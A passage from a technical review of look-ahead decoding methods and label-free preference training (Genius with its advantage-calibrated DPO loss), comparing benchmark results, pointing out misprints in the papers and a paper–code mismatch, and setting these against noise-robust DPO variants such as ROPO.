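| AlfWorld, GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 0.133 | 0.165 |
| AlfWorld, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Three steps | 0.291 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | None | 0.417 | 0.332 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | Three steps | 0.376 | 0.323 |

On AlfWorld, look-ahead more than doubled the correlation with human ratings, to 0.291, but that still accounts for only about 8% of the variance in the ratings. If the 152 data points are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.43.

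Part of the remaining error came from the simulation. The model might wrongly predict that opening a fridge will reveal an apple, then rate the plan as if the apple were there. When Ma and colleagues used an accurate simulator to supply the results of each action, the correlation rose to 0.521. This correction isn't available in mathematics, because the model that proposes a step also generates the later steps used to judge it.

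On GSM8K, look-ahead lowered the correlation by 0.04 and barely changed the calibration error. Ma and colleagues attribute this to slightly lower scores for correct steps, which then overlapped with the scores of ambiguous wrong steps. Without error ranges, the drop could be noise, but the test provides no evidence that look-ahead made the likelihood score better at ranking steps.

Even the 0.417 correlation may overstate how useful the score is, because it pools steps from many problems. Easy problems may have both high scores and correct steps, which would raise the overall correlation, but a decoder has to choose between candidate steps for the same problem.

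### Why the first wrong step is hard to catch

On GSM8K, the average score of the first wrong step fell within the range where most correct steps lay. The wrong solutions did not stand out until a few steps later. All the plotted scores were in a narrow band, from roughly 0.87 to 0.98, so a little noise could change the ranking. If the calibration error was computed from the same scores, the model was far too confident, because an average score of 0.93 and an error of 0.332 would mean that only about 60% of the steps were correct.

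An AlfWorld example in the conference version by Ma and colleagues shows that the score can stay high after a mistake. The task is to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. The agent correctly goes to a side table, which scores 0.99, and then wrongly picks up a mobile phone, which still scores 0.89. Going to the next table scores 0.91. The score falls to 0.45 only two steps after the mistake, when the agent tries to pick up the alarm clock and the game rejects the command.

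A wrong step can be an ordinary sentence that becomes improbable only when later text conflicts with the question or with earlier steps. Look-ahead can expose the error sooner if the simulated continuation reaches that conflict, but a model that has misread the question may never reach one.

### Does look-ahead improve answers?

Accuracy on finished problems shows whether the whole procedure is useful, but it is less direct evidence about the step scores, because a decoder can improve for other reasons. With Llama 3 8B, Predictive Decoding raised GSM8K accuracy from 71.3% to 78.5% and MATH accuracy from 29.7% to 34.0%. Beam search, which also looks for more probable text, reached 78.4% and 34.4%. For this model, more probable solutions tend to be correct more often.

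A majority vote over eight ordinary solutions is simpler than Predictive Decoding and did better on GSM8K, scoring 80.9% with 37% of the computation. On MATH the vote did worse, scoring 31.8%.

Ma and colleagues also replaced the model's own probability with *Math-Shepherd*'s process reward model, which was trained on rollouts checked against reference answers. Look-ahead then reached 87.9% on GSM8K with similar computation, while ordinary generation scored 70.4% in the same experiment. Much of the possible benefit of look-ahead therefore depends on scoring the simulated futures more accurately.

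Longer look-ahead improved accuracy more on some tests than on others. Simulating six steps instead of one raised accuracy only from 77.0% to 78.5% on GSM8K, but from 45.1% to 57.3% on HumanEval, a programming test. On MBPP, another programming test, Predictive Decoding lowered DeepSeek Coder's accuracy from 38.6% to 34.0%.

φ-Decoding has broader results. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and logical reasoning, and the computation on Llama as a multiple of ordinary generation. The last three rows are ablations, experiments in which Xu and colleagues removed one part of the method.

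| Method | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | Computation, Llama |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary generation, as printed | 44.91 | 40.65 | 1 |
| Tree-of-Thoughts | 54.04 | 43.65 | 52 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 53.83 | 44.32 | 134 |
| Predictive Decoding | 56.95 | 43.11 | 51 |
| φ-Decoding | 59.53 | 47.57 | 48 |
| φ-Decoding without look-ahead | 56.55 | 41.48 | 9 |
| φ-Decoding without clustering | 57.56 | 46.62 | 48 |
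| φ-Decoding without pruning | 57.85 | 44.52 | 60 |

φ-Decoding had the highest average on both models, but the comparison has no majority vote over ordinary samples. Since φ-Decoding used 48 times the computation of a single solution, a vote over several dozen solutions would have been an affordable rival.

The Llama average for ordinary generation, the baseline in the φ-Decoding paper, probably contains an error. It includes a score of 58.91% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. *Genius*, by Xu and colleagues, reports 78.33% for the same model on ARC-Challenge and 58.91% on StrategyQA, a different test. The model's scores on GSM8K, GPQA, ReClor and LogiQA are identical in both papers, so someone most likely copied the StrategyQA figure into the wrong column. A score of 78.33% is also more plausible because the smaller Qwen2.5 3B scored 77.47% on ARC-Challenge in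 the φ-Decoding paper.

The conference version of *Genius* by Xu and colleagues keeps both figures. Li and colleagues reprinted 58.91% as the ARC-Challenge baseline in 2026. With 78.33% instead, the baseline average becomes

$$\frac{70.28 + 31.00 + 26.56 + 49.40 + 33.33 + 78.33}{6} = 48.15$$

φ-Decoding's average gain on Llama then falls from 14.62 to 11.38 points, and its gain on ARC-Challenge itself falls from 26.50 to 7.08. The average gain of Martingale Foresight Sampling falls from 15.30 to 12.06 points. The rankings of the methods stay the same.

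Removing look-ahead, so that the program chose steps by their own probability, lowered Llama's average by 2.98 points, leaving 8.40 points of the 11.38-point gain over the corrected baseline. Most of the gain on Llama therefore came from the rest of the procedure, such as keeping several partial solutions and pruning improbable steps. The version without look-ahead also came within half a point of Predictive Decoding while using less than a fifth of the computation.

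Mistral depended far more on look-ahead. Removing it cut the gain from 6.92 points to 0.83. On ReClor, accuracy was 58.2% with look-ahead, 42.4% without it, and 52.2% with ordinary generation.

Clustering added 1.97 points on Llama and 0.95 on Mistral, which fits the idea that agreement corrects some confident mistakes. Pruning, which was mainly meant to save computation, also improved accuracy on both models. φ-Decoding's gains on other models varied widely. Qwen2.5 3B's average rose by 3.80 points but its GPQA score by only 0.22, while Llama 3.1 70B gained 17.2 points on ReClor and 2.0 on GSM8K.

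**Checking step values against outcomes.** Xu and colleagues also tried to measure the accuracy of the step values themselves. At each step, they compared the estimated values of the candidates, $P_1$, with the correctness of their simulated answers, $P_2$:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(P_1(i) - P_2(i)\big)^2$$

Among four decoding methods, those that scored higher on this measure also answered more questions correctly. But the measure treats the methods differently. For ordinary generation and Tree-of-Thoughts, it gives the selected step a value of 1 and every other candidate 0. Even if all the candidates would lead to the right answer, these two methods score lower because the unselected ones have a value of 0. The result is therefore weak evidence that better step values caused the better answers.

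Li and colleagues made a closer comparison by changing only the decoder's scoring rule. Their score, which averages the expected gain in likelihood over several futures, reached 65.2% on ReClor, against 64.0% for φ-Decoding's score. With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about two points. On MATH-500, with a pruning coefficient of 0.8, they reported 38.2% against 37.2%. However, their table of pruning settings lists their own method at 37.2% with a coefficient of 0.8 and 38.2% with 0.6, so the advantage on mathematics may come from the setting.

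In their analysis of ReClor solutions, the log-probability statistics also had a higher variance on incorrect paths (0.994) than on correct ones (0.249), a difference that an average likelihood does not show.

### Where the errors come from

A model can continue confidently from a mistake, which is why Xu and colleagues added clustering to φ-Decoding. Overconfidence can also hurt Guided Decoding, an older method in which the model evaluates its own steps during a beam search. The method raised the GSM8K accuracy of Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, from 72.0% to 80.2%, but lowered that of Llama 3 8B from 71.3% to 63.9%. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to overconfident scores. When *Math-Shepherd*'s reward model guided the same search, accuracy rose to 86.5%.

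The foresight score averages log-probabilities over tokens, so easy tokens can hide a doubtful decision. Suppose a 20-token future has four difficult tokens with log-probabilities of −1.0 and 16 routine ones at −0.1, giving an average of −0.28. If the model then restates its working in another 20 tokens at −0.02 each, the average rises to −0.15, although the reasoning is the same. Repetition is an extreme case because the model can easily predict text it has just written, so training on the score can reward repetition.

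φ-Decoding simulates only one future for each candidate, so the score depends on which future the model happens to write. Xu and colleagues warn in *Genius* that estimates from a few rollouts may be biased. The bias appears when the program compares several noisy scores and keeps the highest. For a single candidate chosen in advance, the noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, and more rollouts reduce the noise.

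**Selecting the highest score.** Suppose $n$ candidate steps are equally good, with the same true foresight score $\mu$, and each measured score has independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest measured score is then expected to exceed $\mu$ by

$$\sigma\, n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, g(z)\, G(z)^{n-1}\, dz$$

where $g$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $G$ is its cumulative distribution function. The excess is $0.56\sigma$ for two candidates, $1.03\sigma$ for four, $1.42\sigma$ for eight and $1.77\sigma$ for 16. Genius compares eight candidates at each step, and φ-Decoding usually starts with 16.

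If eight candidates all have a true score of −0.30 and $\sigma = 0.05$, the highest of their estimated scores will be about −0.23. That candidate's lead is due to chance, so simulating fresh futures from it would still give −0.30 on average.

In practice, candidates differ in their true scores. If those scores are also normally distributed, with standard deviation $s$, the winner's expected true lead over the average candidate is a fraction $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$ of its measured lead. When $s$ and $\sigma$ are equal, that fraction is one half. Averaging eight rollouts per candidate would reduce the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{8}$ and lower the expected excess among eight equal candidates from $1.42\sigma$ to $0.50\sigma$.

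Selection also distorts the next step's advantage, because the program calculates it by subtracting the previous step's foresight score. If the program chose the previous step for its high score, that score is probably too high, so the next step appears to contribute less than it does.

More rollouts can't remove the gap between likelihood and correctness. As the number of samples grows, the average converges to the expected log-probability of the model's continuations, which may still be higher for a wrong step than for a correct one. As a rough illustration, if scores and true step quality were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.376 among the candidates, choosing the highest-scoring of eight steps would give an average gain of $0.376 \times 1.42 = 0.53$ standard deviations over a random choice, compared with 1.42 for a perfect score. Selection would therefore help, but would often miss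 the best step.

### Confidence in newer reasoning models

Most of these experiments used models trained before long written reasoning became common. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, tested whether entropy separates right from wrong answers in newer models. They computed the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens at each position, then averaged it over a first attempt of up to 8,192 tokens. They then calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average entropies of right and wrong answers, divided by their standard deviation.

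On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, $d$ was between 0.72 and 0.82 for two sizes of GPT-OSS and for Qwen3 30B. If entropies are normally distributed, a randomly chosen right answer from these models has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one about 70% of the time. For Llama 3.3 70B, $d$ was only 0.19, which corresponds to 55%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Sharma and Chopra conclude that advanced post-training, including reinforcement learning, makes entropy informative. Their comparison can't establish this, because Llama also differs from the other models in its architecture and training data. Testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would be more convincing.

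The results on AIME are less stable. For the larger GPT-OSS model, $d$ was 1.72 on the 2024 problems and 0.66 on the 2025 problems. Each set has only 30 problems, and at 86% accuracy the 2024 figure depends on about four wrong answers. The study also compares answers to different questions, so part of the separation may reflect how difficult the questions are.

Look-ahead also gives mixed results on a reasoning model. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama 8B, trained on the output of a model that had undergone reinforcement learning, scored 37.8% on AIME 2024 with ordinary generation. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, φ-Decoding raised this to 46.7% (14 of 30 problems), while Predictive Decoding lowered it to 20.0% (six of 30). A single run on so few problems has a standard error of about nine points at 40% accuracy, so φ-Decoding's gain is uncertain. Predictive Decoding's loss is larger and shows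 that look-ahead doesn't automatically work better on a model trained to reason at length.

Averaging may also discard useful information. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examines how token confidence changes over the course of a solution. For each of three benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH and the general-knowledge test MMLU), a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 wrote 128 solutions to each of 1,200 questions. On all three, a learned representation of the confidence sequence separated right from wrong solutions more clearly than the raw sequence did. The evaluation questions were held out from training, so the representation had not simply memorised which problems were easy. But if such an estimator learns from solutions marked right or wrong, using it in self-training would reintroduce labels.

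Explicit training can also make a model's confidence more accurate. *CALIBER* (2026) compares confidence before and after reasoning in models trained to estimate it. On the mathematics set BigMathDigits, a 30-billion-parameter model's confidence before reasoning averaged 0.936 on questions it later answered correctly and 0.912 on those it got wrong. After reasoning, the averages were 0.868 and 0.646, so the gap between them grew from 0.024 to 0.222. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap grew from 0.159 to 0.290. Reasoning therefore helped both models distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones, although the larger model was still 65% confident, on average, when it was wrong. This training requires knowing which answers are correct, and label-free methods don't have that information.

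## How are look-ahead scores turned into training pairs and a loss?

Genius uses foresight scores to build a training set from prompts without answers. For each prompt, the model writes and scores several solutions, and a program sorts some of them into preference pairs. Training on these pairs makes high-scoring solutions more likely. Because the scores are noisy, some pairs will mark the worse solution as better. Xu and colleagues try to reduce the effect of these errors with a modified DPO loss, which weakens part of the training signal when the lower-scoring solution has the larger advantage.

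### From one prompt to four pairs

Xu and colleagues took 25,000 prompts from Magpie and 32,000 from OpenHermes-2.5, two general collections of synthetic data, and trained on each set separately. For each prompt, the program keeps $M = 2$ partial solutions, or beams, and extends them as follows:

1. The policy writes $N = 4$ candidate next steps for each beam, at a sampling temperature of 0.6, which gives eight candidates.
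2. From each candidate, the policy writes one continuation to the end of the response, which gives the candidate's foresight score $f_k$ at step $k$.
3. The program turns the eight scores into probabilities with the softmax formula below.
4. It draws two candidates from this distribution to become the next beams, and stores their foresight scores as $Q_k$.
5. It also forms a preference pair. The winner is the response with the highest foresight score, and the program draws the loser from the other seven in proportion to their softmax probabilities.

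The softmax gives candidate $i$ the probability

$$F_k(i) = \frac{\exp(f_k^{(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(f_k^{(j)}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature.

The program runs this procedure four times per prompt and keeps one pair each time, so the two sets of prompts yield 100,000 and 128,000 pairs. The Magpie prompts alone require 800,000 simulated futures, 32 per prompt. At most eight of those 32 end up in training pairs.

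Each response in a pair is complete and combines the beam so far, the candidate step and the simulated future. Training therefore also uses the text that produced the score, unlike in *VinePPO*. If a good fourth step leads to a simulated future with an arithmetic slip, and that response is preferred, training reinforces the slip too. Look-ahead also chooses only the first four steps, so the last eight steps of a twelve-step solution always come from a single unexamined continuation.

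The program builds all the pairs before training starts, so the policy can't change its own scores as it learns. In test-time reinforcement learning, votes among the model's answers keep producing new pseudo-labels during training.

### How much the scores influence the draws

In this invented example, beam A has a stored score of −0.30 and beam B has one of −0.60. The policy has proposed four steps for each, and the last two columns give the probability of a single draw at two values of $\tau$.

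| Candidate | Stored score of its beam | Foresight score | Draw at $\tau = 0.6$ | Draw at $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A1 | −0.30 | −0.28 | 16% | 32% |
| A2 | −0.30 | −0.31 | 15% | 24% |
| A3 | −0.30 | −0.36 | 14% | 15% |
| A4 | −0.30 | −0.45 | 12% | 6% |
| B1 | −0.60 | −0.35 | 14% | 16% |
| B2 | −0.60 | −0.48 | 11% | 4% |
| B3 | −0.60 | −0.55 | 10% | 2% |
| B4 | −0.60 | −0.66 | 8% | 1% |

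A1 has the highest score, so it is the preferred candidate in the pair at either temperature, but its chance of being kept as a beam depends heavily on the temperature. If the two beams are drawn without replacement, A1 is kept 59% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$ and 31% at $\tau = 0.6$, compared with 25% if the choice were uniformly random.

The Genius paper doesn't give the value of the softmax temperature $\tau$. The sampling command that Xu and colleagues published with their code doesn't set it either, though it does set the number of beams, candidates and foresight steps. Their earlier decoder, φ-Decoding, used 0.6 for its two softmaxes. If Genius does the same, the search picks among the candidates almost at random, and look-ahead would matter mainly for choosing the winner of each pair. The formula for drawing beams also doesn't specify whether the same candidate can be drawn twice. φ-Decoding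 doesn't allow this. If Genius does, the two beams in this example would be identical 13% of the time at $\tau = 0.6$.

Xu and colleagues draw the loser at random from the same distribution, which favours high scores. At $\tau = 0.6$, A2 is 1.8 times as likely as B4 to become the loser, although B4 has the worst score. Random sampling is meant to make the pairs more diverse and to avoid overfitting to similar responses. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues describe the more usual practice, which is to pair the highest-reward response with the lowest.

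This choice makes wrong labels more likely. A1 leads A2 by only 0.03. If each score has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of 0.07. If the two candidates had been picked in advance and nothing else were known about them, A2 would have a 34% chance of having the higher true score. The risk is greater when the winner is picked for having the highest of eight scores. Noise of this size would almost never reverse the order of A1 and B4, which are 0.38 apart.

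### The advantage-calibrated loss

A candidate's score depends partly on the beam it extends, so Xu and colleagues also compute each step's advantage, as in φ-Decoding:

$$A_k = f_k - Q_{k-1}$$

Suppose the program draws B1 as the loser. The winner, A1, has an advantage of $-0.28 + 0.30 = 0.02$, while B1 has an advantage of $-0.35 + 0.60 = 0.25$. A1 has the higher score, but B1 improved much more on the solution it extends. A general rise in scores towards the end of a solution cancels out in this comparison if it affects both beams equally.

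Advantage-calibrated optimisation (ACO), the loss used in Genius, reduces the weight of the loser when its advantage is the larger one. It uses the same log-ratios as DPO, $\Delta_w$ for the winner and $\Delta_l$ for the loser:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACO}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta\Delta_w - \beta\, w\, \Delta_l$$

with the weight

$$w = \min\!\left(1,\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{A_l - A_w}{\alpha}\right)\right)$$

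Here $w$ on its own is the weight, and the subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the winner and loser. The setting $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weight falls. At $\alpha = 1$, the value used in the experiments, A1 and B1 give $w = \exp(-0.23) = 0.79$. When the loser's advantage is no larger than the winner's, $w = 1$ and the loss is ordinary DPO. The loss also approaches DPO for every pair as $\alpha$ grows.

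ACO lacks part of DPO's theoretical justification. In DPO, the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels. If $w$ multiplied the loser's whole reward, a share $1 - w$ of this prompt term would remain. Xu and colleagues drop the term first and then apply the weight to the rest of the loser's reward. For pairs with $w < 1$, the loss is therefore a heuristic modification of DPO, and its justification must come from experiments.

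### When the weight falls below 1

Writing out the two advantages shows which pairs the calibration affects. Let $Q_w$ and $Q_l$ be the stored scores of the beams that the winner and loser extend. Then

$$A_l - A_w = (Q_w - Q_l) - (f_w - f_l)$$

The winner has the highest foresight score, so $f_w - f_l$ is never negative. The weight can fall below 1 only if the stored score of the winner's beam exceeded that of the loser's beam by more than $f_w - f_l$. In the example, the beams' stored scores differ by 0.30 and the candidates' foresight scores differ by 0.07, which leaves the gap of 0.23.

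If both candidates extend the same beam, $Q_w = Q_l$ and the weight is always 1. This is true of every pair from the first step, because all eight candidates start from the prompt. The paper doesn't define a stored score for the prompt, but any common value cancels. At later steps, four of the seven possible losers extend the other beam. If the draws are nearly uniform, about 1.7 of the four pairs per prompt, or 43%, combine different beams. Only some of these meet the condition on the scores, so Genius trains on most of its pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

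The calibration also has a small effect where it applies. With $\alpha = 1$, the loser's weight halves at an advantage gap of 0.69, which is large for scores averaged per token. Even in the example, where the beams differ unusually widely, the weight falls below 1 in 42% of the possible draws at $\tau = 0.6$ and averages 0.95 over all draws. Setting $\alpha = 0.1$ would cut B1's weight to 0.10, but Xu and colleagues plot the weight only for $\alpha$ of 1 and above.

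A gap between the advantages can arise even when the label and both advantages are correct, because the pair compares two complete responses, while an advantage measures the effect of one step. B1 may be an excellent step in a solution that started badly, and A1 a routine step in a solution that was already good. Reducing the loser's weight then weakens the penalty on the good step in B1's response, but also on its weak opening, because $w$ multiplies the log-ratio of the entire response.

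Noise alone can also trigger the calibration. The gap depends on four foresight scores, each from a single simulated future. If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.10 before the program selects a winner. An unlucky simulation can give a sound beam a stored score that is too low. The beam's next step will probably score closer to the true value, so it will seem to have a large advantage.

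### What the weight does to the gradient

The gradient shows how the loss treats the two responses:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-z)$ scales the whole update. Inside the brackets, the first term makes the winner more likely, and the second makes the loser less likely at a fraction $w$ of full strength. Before the first update, all log-ratios are zero, so $z = 0$ and $\sigma(-z) = 0.5$ for any $w$. At that point, the calibration only weakens the push against the loser.

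In an appendix, Xu and colleagues argue that a smaller weight also reduces the overall factor, so the pair has less influence on training. They write this factor correctly as $1 - \sigma(z)$, but then set it equal to $\beta w \Delta_l - \beta\Delta_w$, which is $-z$ and should be $\sigma(-z)$. The printed version would be zero at the start of training, so the model would never learn, and it would be negative whenever $\Delta_w$ exceeded $w\Delta_l$. The mistake is in the analysis and doesn't change the loss.

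Their conclusion also needs a condition, even with the formula corrected. Reducing $w$ lowers $\sigma(-z)$ only if the loser's log-ratio is positive, meaning that the loser has become more likely than it was under the reference model. DPO-style training usually aims for the opposite. In the earlier DPO example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the winner's log-probability rose by 2 and the loser's fell by 3. The two losses then compare as follows:

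| | DPO | ACO, $w = 0.79$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| $z$ | 0.500 | 0.438 |
| Overall factor $\sigma(-z)$ | 0.378 | 0.392 |
| Push towards the winner, in units of $\beta$ | 0.378 | 0.392 |
| Push against the loser, in units of $\beta$ | 0.378 | 0.312 |

The calibration reduces the push against the loser by 17% but increases the push towards the winner by 4%. If the loser's log-probability had risen by 3 instead, the overall factor would have fallen from 0.525 to 0.510, consistent with the prediction in the appendix.

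ACO therefore gives little protection against a wrong label. If B1 is correct and A1 is wrong, ACO weakens the push away from B1, but the push towards A1 stays at full strength, and would even if the weight were zero. In self-consistency preference optimisation, a narrow vote weakens both pushes.

A useful side effect of the lower weight is some extra pressure on the model to keep the winner likely. A drop in log-probability shared by both responses doesn't change the DPO loss, but it raises the ACO loss when $w < 1$. If the winner falls by 1 and the loser by 6, DPO gives the same $z$ of 0.5 as in the table, while ACO gives 0.377 and so a higher loss.

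**Shared openings.** The two responses in a pair often begin with the same steps. If they extend the same beam, $w = 1$ and the gradients of the shared steps cancel exactly. Training then acts only on the candidate steps and the futures that follow them, so complete responses can still provide a step-level signal. Responses that extend different beams may also share earlier steps. If $w < 1$, training raises the probability of those shared steps with $1 - w$ times the strength it applies to the winner, or about a fifth for A1 and B1.

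### A different weight in the published code

The ACO function that Xu and colleagues published on the project's front page sets the weight to the larger of 1 and the exponential, whereas the paper describes the smaller. The paper's formula is written as a clip with the single bound 1, which could mean either, but the text states that a loser with the larger advantage gets a smaller weight, so the formula must mean the smaller of the two.

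For the eight candidates above, with A1 as the winner, the two versions give these weights:

| Loser | $A_l - A_w$ | Weight in the paper | Weight in the code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A2 | −0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| A3 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| A4 | −0.17 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| B1 | 0.23 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| B2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| B3 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| B4 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

The published function applies ordinary DPO to the pairs that the paper's method is supposed to relax. When the score and the advantage agree, it penalizes the loser more strongly. One could defend this as giving more weight to clearer comparisons, but it differs from the paper's method.

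It also affects pairs from the same beam, which no longer reduce to DPO. With a weight above 1, the net gradient on the shared steps lowers their probability. For A1 and A4, this downward push is 19% as strong as the push towards the winner, so training would make the opening that led to the highest-scoring response slightly less likely.

If the experiments used the function as published, their results are evidence for this second version and don't test the calibration described in the paper. Anyone reproducing Genius would have to try both versions.

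The code doesn't settle the value of $\beta$ either, because the function requires the user to supply it, and the paper doesn't report it. The machine-learning library PyTorch gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.5 for DPO, with 0.1 as the default. $\beta$ determines how soon a pair stops having much effect on training. In ordinary DPO, the overall factor falls to 0.1 when the two log-ratios differ by 22 at $\beta = 0.1$, but by only 4.4 at $\beta = 0.5$. The paper does give the learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and the batch size, 128 pairs. Such a small learning rate is normal for DPO. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the method caught on only after practitioners found that it needed surprisingly low learning rates.

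### Other losses for noisy preferences

Wrong labels are also common in preference data from people and from other models. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of these labels are wrong. Several methods modify DPO to tolerate wrong labels without using step advantages.

Label smoothing assumes that each label has a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ of being the wrong way round. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse a version called conservative DPO, which they credit to Mitchell. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the DPO loss for the pair as labelled and $\mathcal{L}'$ the loss with the two responses swapped, the smoothed loss is

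$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'$$

Its gradient has the same direction as DPO's, but is scaled by $\sigma(-z) - \varepsilon$. This factor reaches zero when the model's implied confidence in the label is $1 - \varepsilon$. Above that, the factor is negative and training lowers the confidence. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, training stops separating the pair once the model is 90% confident.

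This limits overconfidence, but the expected loss under random flips still differs from the loss on clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues remove the bias by subtracting the swapped loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L} - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Averaging the loss over the two possible labels shows why this works. A correct label has probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and a flipped one $\varepsilon$, so the swapped losses cancel and the clean loss remains. The overall factor becomes $\sigma(-z) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is larger than DPO's for every pair. Robust DPO therefore relies on the extra pushes from correct labels to outweigh those from wrong labels over many examples. It doesn't protect the model from an individual wrong label.

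The price is a greater need for data. For a simplified class of policies, and provided the starting model covers the relevant responses well, the bound on the shortfall in reward grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ the number of policy parameters. Keeping the bound the same takes about 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%. The theory also treats $\varepsilon$ as known. Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation in practice, but a label-free method has no trusted labels with which to check the choice.

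ROPO, short for robust preference optimisation, doesn't need to know the flip rate for its loss. Liang and colleagues start from a weakness in DPO. When the model strongly disagrees with a label, $\sigma(-z)$ is close to 1 and DPO gives the pair its greatest influence. This helps if the model is wrong and does harm if the label is. They add a second term to the loss, here with $\kappa$ as its relative weight:

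$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ROPO}} = \frac{4\kappa}{(1+\kappa)^2}\big[-\log\sigma(z) + \kappa\,\sigma(-z)\big]$$

The second term can't exceed $\kappa$, so its gradient fades for pairs where the model's preference is strongly opposed to the label. The table below compares the size of each method's gradient at three values of $z$, in units of $\beta$. Conservative and robust DPO use $\varepsilon = 0.2$, ROPO uses $\kappa = 14$ from its main experiments, and ACO uses the weight of 0.79 from the example.

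| Loss | Model disagrees with label, $z = -3$ | Start of training, $z = 0$ | Model agrees with label, $z = 3$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Robust DPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| ROPO | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| ACO, push towards winner | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| ACO, push against loser | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Only ROPO makes a smaller update when the model strongly favors the response labeled worse than when it favors neither. Its weight depends on the model's current preference between the two responses, which changes during training, whereas ACO sets its weight in advance from the foresight scores. These two kinds of information differ enough that a method could use both.

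Midway through training, ROPO also discards the pairs with the highest losses, usually the top 20%. It then generates new responses to the prompts from those pairs to form replacement pairs. In one test on summaries of Reddit posts, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO losses had flipped labels, compared with about 34% of those with the highest DPO losses.

Liang and colleagues tested these methods by flipping labels in three datasets and training two models on each. GPT-4 compared the outputs with reference responses. Without added flips, robust DPO had a lower win rate than DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset. With 20% of the labels flipped, it was ahead in three, and with 40%, in all six, which fits the idea that its correction helps only when the noise is high. ROPO beat both throughout. With 40% of the labels flipped, Mistral 7B's win rate on the Reddit summaries was 75.8%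 with ROPO, 52.6% with robust DPO and 49.6% with DPO. ROPO already led DPO by 16 points without added flips, so its lead at 40% can't be attributed to noise tolerance alone.

An ablation on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, measured the effect of each part of ROPO. With 40% of the preference labels flipped, the new loss raised DPO's win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding replacement pairs lowered it to 87.7%. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part, but the loss accounts for most of the gain. This matters for Genius because Xu and colleagues changed only the optimisation method when they compared ACO with ROPO, and they describe only ROPO's loss.

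Their appendix also misprints both rival losses. It shows the two terms of conservative DPO with the responses in the same order, which would make the loss identical to DPO for any $\varepsilon$, although the gradient factor it gives is correct. If the comparison with ROPO used the formula as printed, it did not test the original method.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also weights pairs unequally. It finds that DPO's $\beta$ gives some protection against poor individual responses but not against flipped pairs, and adds a second parameter that controls how much each pair counts.

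### Errors that all the futures share

The guarantees for robust DPO and ROPO assume that flips are random and that fewer than half the labels are wrong. Random flips at a rate $\eta$ pull DPO's best estimate towards an even split. If one response should win 90% of the time and 20% of the labels are flipped, DPO's best estimate becomes 74%. Liang and colleagues prove that the extra term in their loss, used alone, still identifies the response that should win more often for any flip rate below one half.

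In Genius, the same model writes the steps, simulates the futures and supplies the scores, so its errors can be systematic. In the earlier discounted-coat example, the mistaken shortcut to £68 had the highest foresight score. If it also scores highest in repeated simulations, the label for that prompt will be wrong nearly every time (an effective flip rate close to 100%), and ROPO's extra term would lead the model to settle on the mistake.

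ACO does not help with that pair either, because the choice comes at the first step, where all candidates start from the prompt and the weight is 1. The loss is then ordinary DPO, which trains the model towards £68 whichever correct response the program draws as the loser.

Later steps can combine a mistaken beam with a correct one, but subtracting the stored score hides a lasting bias. Suppose a misconception adds the same amount $b$ to every foresight score along a mistaken beam. The advantage is then

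$$(f_k + b) - (Q_{k-1} + b) = f_k - Q_{k-1}$$

The advantage no longer contains the bias, but the foresight score used to pick the winner still contains all of it. For example, if a mistaken beam's score rises from −0.12 to −0.10 and a correct one's rises from −0.35 to −0.30, the mistaken response wins. The advantages are 0.02 and 0.05, so the weight is 0.97 and the calibration changes almost nothing.

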